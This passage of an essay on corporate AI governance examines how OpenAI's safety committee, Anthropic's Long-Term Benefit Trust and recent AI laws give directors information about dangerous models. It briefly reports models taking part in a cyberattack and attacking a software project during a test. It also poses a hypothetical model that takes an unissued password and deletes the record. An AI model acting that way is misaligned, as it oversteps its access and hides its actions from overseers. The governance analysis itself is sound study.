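There is a good case that the committee is a real check. It can halt a model that meets every written threshold. Its chair has said under oath that it has delayed releases, and two attorneys general have an interest in whether OpenAI preserves the committee's powers. Its members also seem to have fewer ties to OpenAI's business than the rest of the board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Of the committee's four members before Christiano joined, only D'Angelo was among the six, because Quora runs a service that is a major OpenAI customer.

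The committee's most useful power may be asking for information. Requesting another week of test results is more routine than a veto, and it delays the launch until the committee receives them, so executives have a reason to send complete information the first time.

The opposing argument is that the committee depends on the company's leadership for its information. Leadership chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group, makes the release decision and briefs the committee on the evaluations. Kolter also has a right to information that the company's directors receive, but the directors depend on the same executives. The committee can ask for more, but to do so its part-time members have to know what is missing.

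The committee would benefit from its own staff, but there is no public sign that it has any. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its charitable programmes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the operating company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to play down the committee's work.

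The overlap between the boards is another weakness. Before Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee would need those directors' support in a dispute over staff or resources.

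Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee is a real check on the models management brings to it. The Hugging Face incident suggests that it is a much weaker check on everything that happens earlier, although the committee may have done more than OpenAI has disclosed. More power over releases would not fix that weakness. It would probably help more to have a few evaluators who work only for the committee and can read test logs and incident reports without going through leadership, and the agreements already give the Foundation a basis for requesting them.

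OpenAI could settle some of the uncertainty without revealing anything sensitive about its models. The 2025 agreements require the company to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include in that report when the committee delayed releases or required safeguards, what money and staff the committee has, and how it learned of the incidents.

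## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its right to information

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, consists of outsiders who neither work for the company nor own shares in it. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the people who oversee the company on the charity's behalf also sit on its board. Anthropic's arrangement separates the trustees from the business, but it also gives them less direct access to information about the models. They need some of that information to judge whether the directors are overseeing the models well.

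### A trust with a single share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic did not think this was enough, because the legal form leaves directors accountable only to stockholders. Anthropic created the trust to give directors a reason to favor the public interest when a decision has consequences far beyond the company.

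Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as a family's children, but under Delaware law a purpose trust can serve an aim instead. This trust's aim, taken from Anthropic's charter, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the trust's terms. They helped design it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know the terms well but are not neutral judges of them. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Sitting trustees now choose new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, and each trustee serves a one-year term.

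The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The stock pays nothing, so the trust does not profit when Anthropic does well. At first the trust could elect only one of five directors, but the number rose as time passed and the company raised money. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors a majority.

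That majority lasted less than six weeks, because Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May. On 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but had filled only three, with Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Stockholders had elected the other three directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so the vacancy moved the deciding vote from the trust's directors to the manager they were supposed to oversee.

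### What the trustees can ask for

The trustees' rights to information come from two documents. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation entitles them to advance notice of certain actions, and a separate agreement lets them ask the company for information and resources.

According to Morley and colleagues, the notice covers key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. loops gives two examples from the 2026 certificate, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trust learns of each beforehand, presumably so that its directors have a chance to stop the deal. An earlier version of the certificate gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale of stock carrying half or more of the votes. That gives people with other jobs time to contact four directors, but hardly enough to find out how dangerous a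 model is.

The right to ask is much wider. Trustees can request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose", and since that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, almost any safety question seems to fall within it. The inclusion of resources matters because a director's statutory right of inspection covers only records that already exist, while a trustee can also ask for an engineer's time or, on a natural reading, for a new test. In the invented company whose evaluator stopped every attempt after six hours, a trustee with this right could have asked for the longer run.

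Morley and colleagues give two examples of when Anthropic may refuse a request. It may do so to protect customers' confidential information, or if the cost or effort would be "clearly unreasonable" and would "manifestly" outweigh what the trust stood to gain. The words "clearly" and "manifestly" favour the trustees. Anthropic also has about $131 billion on hand, according to the accounts cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so it cannot easily refuse a few more test runs because of their cost. It could more plausibly object to the effort. If only six people understand an evaluation, lending two of them to the trust for three weeks before a launch is a real burden, and managers will be the ones describing how heavy it is.

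These two grounds are examples, so there may be others. Morley and colleagues don't explain who settles a dispute over a refusal. The trustees cannot use the court procedure that lets directors inspect records. Their right is contractual, so they would presumably have to sue for breach of contract, which is slow and public. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's own board decides what the Foundation reasonably needs from the company.

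Even with a generous right to ask for information, trustees have to know that there is something to ask about, and whether they know depends on what managers send them unprompted. Boards of AI developers generally face the same problem.

### What managers have to report

The main reporting duties come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The board was already receiving the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards in 2025. By mid-2026 the trust was also receiving regular safety briefings. It could request an outside review of the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose, and it had to approve the reviewers.

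The power to approve reviewers is the most useful of these, because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, even without meaning to. Trustees don't need to be experts to use this power, because they can ask a reviewer how many attempts the testers made, what the testers left out and who on the staff disagreed. But management can still propose the names, so approving a reviewer gives the trustees less control than choosing one.

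Managers decide what goes into a briefing, as with any other summary, and Crawford and Sobel's model gives a reason to expect the good news in it to be vague. A trust briefed on safety only every few months may also learn about a model after staff have used it for weeks. In 2026, OpenAI released its Astra model to the public less than a month after a preliminary warning about it.

The trust's lack of a veto may also make managers more candid with it. In Adams and Ferreira's account of friendly boards, chief executives talk more freely to people who advise them than to people who can overrule them. Anthropic's trustees advise the company's leaders but cannot block a model themselves, so managers risk less by speaking frankly to them than OpenAI's managers do by speaking frankly to the Safety and Security Committee. Managers still have some reason to be guarded, because the trustees choose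 the people who can dismiss the chief executive.

### What the plan to sell shares changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported a few days later that the company planned to list its shares that month. Under the terms of the offer, the trust keeps its power to elect most directors, and the founders get control of most other votes.

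| Class of stock | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
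| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share, and that the founders keep it even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have promised to. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four founders are enough to direct it.

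The founders' share of the vote is higher than 50.1% because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven own about 10% of the company and at least 10% of Class A. If they vote together, their Class A shares add at least five percentage points, bringing their share of the vote to about 55%.

The founders' vote decides who fills the board seats that the trust does not control. The trust's four directors could in principle outvote the other three on any question, including whether to dismiss the chief executive. But under the new terms, the board's nominating committee can send one of the directors chosen by the trust to a vote of employees. If the employees rejected that director, the trust would hold only three of the seven seats, at least until it found a replacement. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders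 and the employees together can overrule the trust.

The makeup of the nominating committee therefore matters. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on it but exempts any "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power to elect most of the board thus let an executive help decide which of the trust's directors should face the staff.

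An employee vote can be a useful source of information, because people who work with the models know things about them that trustees don't. An engineer may have watched a director ignore a safety warning, or may know that a director whom executives dislike asks good questions. But employees also own stock and report to the executives, and the 2023 letter supporting Altman showed that nearly an entire staff can side with a chief executive without seeing the board's evidence. A director who had insisted on delaying a profitable model might do poorly in such a vote.

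Anthropic also set up a safety and risk committee of its board, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Anthropic had lost marks in the 2025 comparison of safety frameworks for not having such a committee. The committee may also help the trust, which apparently chose both members. As directors, both have a statutory right to inspect the company's records, which the trustees lack. A trustee who was refused records could raise the matter with Narasimhan or Liddell, who could demand the records and have a court enforce the demand. They might not be free to share the records with the trustee, since directors owe the company confidentiality, but they could act on what they learned.

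Neither man comes from AI research. Narasimhan has relevant experience from running a drug company, which has to decide when the evidence is good enough to proceed and whose products can kill people if somebody misjudges the test results. But a drug trial has a fixed protocol and an outside regulator, while Anthropic designs most of the tests for its models and decides when to stop them.

The balance of power will shift toward the trust as the founders leave. Once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, and the trust will keep its power to elect the majority indefinitely. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees' ability to learn about the models may therefore matter more in ten years than it does now.

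### Who the trustees are

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees should have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold no equity, and the company pays them only for their time and service, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026.

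The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. He shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

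The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He had joined the trust only in January. Trustees are supposed to gain nothing from pleasing the company, but a well-paid job there is a financial interest that a ban on owning shares does not cover. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. A waiting period between the two roles would address this conflict of interest.

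Two of the first trustees knew the field better. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024. Christiano, who would probably have been the trustee best able to interpret an evaluation, now reads evaluations for a competitor as a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Stubbs partly fills that gap. He has spent his career on measurements in which a small error could reverse the conclusion, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research when an AI model gives different answers to the same question. He can ask whether 20 attempts are enough without knowing how to build a model.

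### A disagreement over internal use

Suppose Anthropic has finished training a new model and wants its own engineers to use it. In 2 of 40 test runs, the model took a password it had not been given and deleted the record of doing so. Managers approve the model for staff because they think extra monitoring will catch this behavior. If the trustees knew, they would want the model withheld until someone had found the cause. The danger is realistic, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK government test in July 2026.

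Managers would have strong reasons to go ahead. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better models, and the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test of Anthropic's mission comes if the public benefit "becomes costly". A delay to internal use would meet that condition because it would slow the company's work on better models.

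The timings below are invented, but the steps follow the trust's known rights.

| Day | What managers do | What directors know | What trustees know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve the model for staff | Perhaps that a new model exists | Probably nothing |
| 20 | Give the trust its regular briefing | The same summary as the trust | Two "anomalies", now under control |
| 23 | Receive a request for the transcripts | That the trustees are worried, if someone tells them | That the summary left out the deletions |
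| 35 | Hand over the transcripts and propose outside reviewers | Whatever their committee has asked for | What happened, but not why |
| 70 | Receive the review | The reviewers' findings | The reviewers' findings |

The trustees hear nothing on day 0 because their right to notice would probably not apply. It covers certain actions by the board, but managers can let staff use a model without a board vote, and internal use does not transfer the model to anyone else. The trust might well hear in advance if Anthropic proposed to transfer the model to another company. But a model that tends to steal passwords can do serious damage from inside the company that made it, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face attack.

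On day 23, Anthropic has weak grounds for refusing to share the transcripts. They come from tests, so they contain no customer's secrets, and copying them takes almost no effort. Waiting would weaken the trustees' position. After a few weeks of internal use, the most informative records would come from real tasks, some of which might involve customers' code, and Anthropic could then legitimately withhold parts of them.

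By day 70 the trustees might have good evidence that they were right, but they could not switch the model off. They could try to persuade the directors, who have the final authority. If their own directors disagreed, the trustees could remove one and elect another. But the trust would have one fewer vote until the replacement arrived, and with three directors on each side, the certificate in force that autumn gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote. The trustees would therefore need a successor ready before removing a director. More than four months after Kreps left, they had not found a successor for him.

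The design works much better for slow disagreements than for quick ones. If managers ignored the trustees' concerns about several models over two years, the trustees could gradually build a board that took those concerns seriously. But they are poorly placed to stop a particular model from doing damage in its first month. Transferring a sufficiently capable model already requires advance notice. If using one internally did too, the argument would start before day 0 instead of on day 23. This change would require no new power over the company, and managers would only have to send one extra message.

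### The critics and the replies to them

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) made the best-known case against the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He objected that Anthropic had cited the trust as a safeguard without publishing its terms, and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The trust is meant to resist investors, so it would be worth little if they could remove it whenever it did.

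Morley and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They call this a failsafe against trustees who misuse their power, and say that the required majority grows over time. They add that stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the trust. Delaware's statute on purpose trusts allows such suits, which should matter only if trustees break the trust's own rules.

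The certificate protects the trust better than Stein-Perlman first feared. loops found no clause in it that would let stockholders override the trust, and converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares requires the trust's consent. An earlier version also required three-quarters of the board to approve any amendment that modified the trust, so two directors loyal to the trust could have blocked such an amendment on a board of seven. loops infers that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public as of 7 October 2026, and neither was a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint. loops thought Anthropic might publish both as part of the listing, and urged it to publish them immediately.

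The founders' new voting power complicates this argument, and neither side had to consider it in 2024. If their 50.1% counts towards the majority needed to change the trust, outside investors can never reach that majority without them. The founders would then be the trust's best protection against outside investors and also the people best placed to weaken it. How reassuring that is depends on one's confidence in the seven founders, though the trust was meant to reduce the need for such confidence.

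Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, wrote in 2026, before Stubbs joined, that the trust seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control over AI less well. He added that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so the trustees may take the danger more seriously than their careers suggest. Mowshowitz, writing after Stubbs's appointment, still thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

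Shah said the trust's role was to appoint directors who would balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit. Trustees who know how to run institutions may be better at picking such directors than a brilliant engineer would be. This is a reasonable defence as far as appointments go, but Anthropic also describes the trust as advising the board and management on how to reduce AI's risks, and trustees need technical help for that. They can use their right to request resources to get it. A single full-time evaluator, chosen by the trustees and paid by Anthropic, would improve the trust's information more than another distinguished trustee would.

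The criticism that the trust has acted slowly is harder to answer. Under an earlier version of the certificate, the trust would gain its full voting power in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By one count the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, but trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026. How "money raised" is defined may explain part of the delay. The trust also had vacancies among its own members and on the board throughout the summer of 2026. Careful trustees may take months to find a director who understands AI and has no stake in a competitor, and loops suspects that a conflict of interest drove Kreps out. But because the chief executive breaks ties, a vacant board seat affects the board's votes in the same way however careful the search is.

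Outsiders have little chance to judge the trustees' work because most of it is private. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to repeat every year, helps a little. In it, managers assess their own progress towards five goals, starting with whether researchers have solved the technical problems of AI safety, and the trust closes with its own commentary. Managers know that the trustees can use this commentary to object publicly if managers have withheld information from them. The commentary would be more informative if the trustees listed each year how many requests for information they made, how many the company refused, and why.

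## What AI laws require developers to report to their own boards

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee get their information mainly under company documents and private agreements, although two attorneys general helped set OpenAI's terms. Four recent sets of rules require developers to report dangerous capabilities and serious incidents: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Almost all of these reports go to regulators or the public, and directors see them only if somebody in the company passes them on.

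### The European code gives boards a role but few reports

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can show it meets them by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

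Measure 8.1 of the code comes closest to a duty to report to the board. A large company can satisfy it by dividing responsibility for a model's risks into four roles. Executives who run research and products manage the risks. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors how they manage them. A board committee or other independent body oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit assures the overseers that the process is adequate.

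This is close to the internal audit team that Schuett proposed, and it gives directors a source of information outside the launch team. But the assurance covers the company's processes, not what a model can do. In the invented company whose evaluator stopped each attempt after six hours, an auditor could have reported truthfully that the evaluator followed the procedure. The code sets no minimum frequency or contents for the assurance, and it lets the company send it to "another suitable independent body" instead of the board. Financial supervisors are stricter about delegation. Under *Supervisory expectations for the management body* (2025), from the EU securities regulator ESMA, a board stays accountable for whatever it delegates.

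Measure 8.2 may be more useful to a director who wants to know more. It requires board oversight of whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. A director could cite it when asking whether evaluators had stopped a test to save money.

The code is much more precise about what companies must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company must send its safety framework within five business days of approving it, and a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The Model Report must describe testers' access and resources and include any available reports from outside evaluators. An AI Office official might therefore learn of the six-hour limit before the company's directors did.

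Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *Article 101* of the AI Act also allows the Commission to fine companies that give it incomplete or misleading information, but sets no fine for giving the same incomplete information to the company's own board.

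### Three American laws and an auditor

The three state laws place their main duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

California's law came first. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions directors only in its provision on an anonymous channel for staff. That provision requires the company to share employees' disclosures with directors every quarter. The framework must also describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company decides what those are.

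SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The statute gives directors no equivalent right to receive this information without asking. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds only partial or vague alignment between SB 53 and ten principles of AI governance, and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

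The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention directors. Developers must give the state the names of three people who can answer its questions, but none of them has to sit on the board. The act closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days California allows. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

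Illinois added an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The auditor's report must describe material failures to comply and assess whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

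Illinois law does not require anyone to give the full safety audit report to the developer's board. US law on financial audits does better. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors at each listed company has hired and overseen the accountants who audit its finances, and the accountants report directly to that committee. Illinois could have copied this arrangement, but it lets developers decide who hires the safety auditor and who reads the full report.

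The table gives the main provisions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties.

| Rule and start date | Reports sent outside the company | Reports to directors | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code; Commission can enforce the AI Act's model rules since 2 August 2026 | Framework (Measure 1.4); Model Report (7.7); first incident report in 2 to 15 days (9.3) | Assurance about processes, to the board or another independent body (8.1) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
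| SB 53; January 2026 | Framework, model reports and summaries on internal use (§22757.12); incidents in 15 days (§22757.13) | Staff disclosures, quarterly (Labor Code §1107.1) | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE; 1 January 2027 | Framework and model reports (§1421); summaries on internal use, and incidents in 72 hours (§1422) | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315; January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | As in New York, plus a published audit (Section 10) | Summaries of staff disclosures, quarterly | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

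### How a report to a regulator can help a director

These duties to report outside the company can still help directors, because the new rules force companies to create more records, which directors of Delaware companies can inspect. The EU code, for example, requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of its evaluations and a record of its key decisions about risk. A director who doesn't know which files to request can ask for everything the company has sent to EU or California authorities, which takes no technical knowledge.

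The laws also make it riskier for directors to ignore a safety framework. All three states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so such a failure is now unlawful, and directors of Delaware corporations may not knowingly let their company break the law. Stockholders relied on that rule when they sued directors of Facebook's parent company over violations of a privacy order, and the defendants settled during the trial in July 2025.

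A $1 million fine is too small to get a board's attention, since it is less than 0.001% of the cash that Anthropic reported in its prospectus. The European maximum of 3% of turnover is more serious.

Timing and definitions limit the benefit further. American developers may publish their report on the day they release the model, which is too late to inform a director's decision. Some events also fall outside the definitions. California counts an incident as critical if, for example, a loss of control causes death or injury, or a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. Only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, counts as catastrophic. Deception by a model counts as a critical incident only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face may not have met any of these conditions.

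The EU code would probably have applied to the attack, because it covers serious cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. The company must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, so the five days would have started only then. Neither the European nor the Californian rule would have required anyone to tell a director.

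### The order that put Facebook's privacy reports before its directors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote a much more demanding rule for a single company. A 2012 order already required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to examine its privacy controls every two years and report to the FTC. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that time Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of many of its users, but the reports to the FTC missed this major privacy failure.

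In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a new order, which a court approved in April 2020. The order required the board to have an independent privacy committee whose members were hard to remove. The committee approved the appointment of the company's privacy compliance officers, and only the committee could dismiss them. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and could face personal penalties for a false certification.

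The outside assessor now also had to report to the privacy committee every quarter. The order required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' statements, and the FTC could veto the company's choice of assessor. A director could therefore hear about a weak control from someone Zuckerberg could not simply replace.

There is little public evidence on how well this worked, and it is mixed. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses broad enough to pose substantial risks to the public. The FTC also accused Meta of misleading parents about a messaging app for children and of letting some outside apps keep access to users' data longer than it had promised. Meta disputed the accusations and called the FTC's action a political stunt. Some of the alleged conduct predated the court's approval of the order.

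The assessor seems to have done a better job than the one under the 2012 order, since this time the problems came out. It is much harder to tell whether the directors made good use of the reports, because outsiders have not seen the committee's minutes. If the directors heard about the gaps every quarter, either they failed to get them fixed quickly or the gaps take years to fix.

### Data protection officers and the highest level of management

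European privacy law applies a milder version of the same idea to far more organisations. Since May 2018, public bodies and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale have had to appoint a data protection officer, who must report directly to the highest level of management. The employer must provide adequate resources, may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, and may not dismiss the officer for doing it.

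In 2023, regulators in 25 European countries and institutions surveyed data protection officers and their employers, and received more than 17,000 responses. The European Data Protection Board published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the necessary skills and were not told how to do their work. But regulators also found that some officers had too few resources or conflicting duties, and that some did not report to the highest level of management. The officers and employers were reporting on their own practices, so the real position may be worse.

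Having an officer report directly to the top of a company can fail to serve its purpose if the officer has conflicting duties. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so had to judge decisions made under their own authority. An AI developer would have the same problem if its head of safety were also responsible for meeting a launch date.

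The law specifies who receives the officer's reports but not what they must contain. New York's Department of Financial Services has stricter rules for banks and insurers, whose heads of information security have had to report to the board in writing at least once a year since 2017, covering material risks, major incidents and how well the security programme works. An office in the same department will administer the RAISE Act and may add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The department could use its existing rule as a model for one on reports to AI developers' directors, although a developer might argue that the power to add requirements covers only reports to the state or the public.

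### The case for a required safety report

Such a rule would ease the problem that Adams and Ferreira described, because executives would be less free to withhold information from a strict board. It would also help directors interpret what a report leaves out. If every report must list the tests that staff proposed but did not run, an empty list means that no proposed test was skipped, and somebody can later check that claim.

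The UK government's *Mapping Cyber Governance Code to WEF Principles* offers a starting point. It advises boards to require formal reports on cybersecurity at least quarterly, choose measures to track and set an acceptable limit for each. For an AI developer, a useful report would contain at least:

- every model in training, in internal use or close to release, including any that the company decided its safety framework did not cover
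- the result of each test for dangerous capabilities, with the number of attempts, the time allowed and why the testers stopped
- tests that staff proposed, postponed or abandoned
- disagreements about whether a model had reached a threshold, in the dissenters' own words
- incidents and near misses, with the date on which staff first noticed something wrong
- training runs and evaluations that nobody was monitoring
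- everything the company sent to a regulator in the period.

In the invented company, this report would have shown the directors the six-hour limit, the two dissenters and the suggestion to test for three more weeks. Knowing this, they might still have approved the launch. At OpenAI, the list of unmonitored activities might have revealed the gap that mattered in the Hugging Face attack, if staff knew about it.

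A quarterly report alone would be too slow for a model released as soon after its first warning as Astra was. The report would need an urgent version, triggered by an incident or a crossed threshold and due no later than the notice to the regulator.

### Box-ticking, lawyers and long papers

Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the Facebook settlement, thought it made the company document its privacy decisions but not respect users' privacy. The same could happen with safety reports, with managers learning which phrases directors accept and the board noting each report and moving on. Silicon Valley Bank failed despite frequent committee meetings. Someone outside management could partly remedy this by comparing a sample of each report with the original test logs, as Facebook's assessor was supposed to do with privacy controls.

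Lawyers could do more than indifference to make these reports less useful. Stockholders of a Delaware company can often obtain papers that directors received, and people harmed by a model may be able to get them through a lawsuit. A careful lawyer would therefore want to replace "we don't know whether the model can do this" with "evaluation is continuing". Legislators could bar the use of these reports in lawsuits, but that would also protect directors who read a clear warning and did nothing. Letting testers write a short section that nobody else may edit seems a better compromise, although some testers would still censor themselves.

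The most practical difficulty is the length of the reports. Suppose a developer has ten models in use or training and runs 30 tests on each in a quarter. A director who spends four hours on the results has 48 seconds for each one. The IET's *Code of Practice*, guidance on cybersecurity and safety from a British engineering institution, warns that the only people responsible for the combined risk may be too senior to have the necessary technical competence or capacity for detail; a longer report would not help them.

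Directors would need a summary of two or three pages, with the full results available. Whoever writes the summary decides what the directors notice, as the launch executive did in the invented company. As in the Facebook order, the committee could approve that person's appointment and be the only body able to dismiss them. None of the four AI rules requires this.

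## How staff can reach directors without going through the chief executive

Even with a required safety report, directors would depend on whoever wrote the summary. Staff who have worked on a model can correct a misleading summary if they have their own way to reach the board. There are three main routes. A protected disclosure is a report of danger or wrongdoing for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. An internal audit team of employees examines the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to management. Direct contact is any conversation or message between a researcher and a director, such as the memo Sutskever sent to three of OpenAI's directors in 2023.

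These routes suit different kinds of information. In the invented company, the evaluator could tell a director that she had stopped every attempt after six hours. An auditor might find the time limit by comparing the board's paper with the test logs. But the evaluator would struggle to make a protected disclosure about it, because nobody had broken a rule and a short test is not an obvious danger to the public.

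| Route | Who starts it | What it suits | Protection for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | The employee | A serious danger or a breach of the law | Statute, if the employee, the subject and the recipient all qualify |
| Internal audit | Auditors, under a plan the board approves | Controls that work badly | Mainly the auditors' independence from management |
| Direct contact | Either side | Doubts and disagreements | Company policy, unless the message also qualifies as a protected disclosure |

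### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must then send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response.

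At least once a quarter, the company must share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the disclosure with that person. Everyone else must still receive it, so a complaint about the chief executive should reach the rest of the board. But the exception does not forbid anyone from showing the disclosure to the accused person. The company also decides who runs the channel, and could choose a lawyer whom the chief executive can dismiss.

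A report filed just after a quarterly update could take three months to reach the directors, far longer than OpenAI took to release Astra after its first public warning. Anonymity may not protect an evaluator much if only three people know the information she reported.

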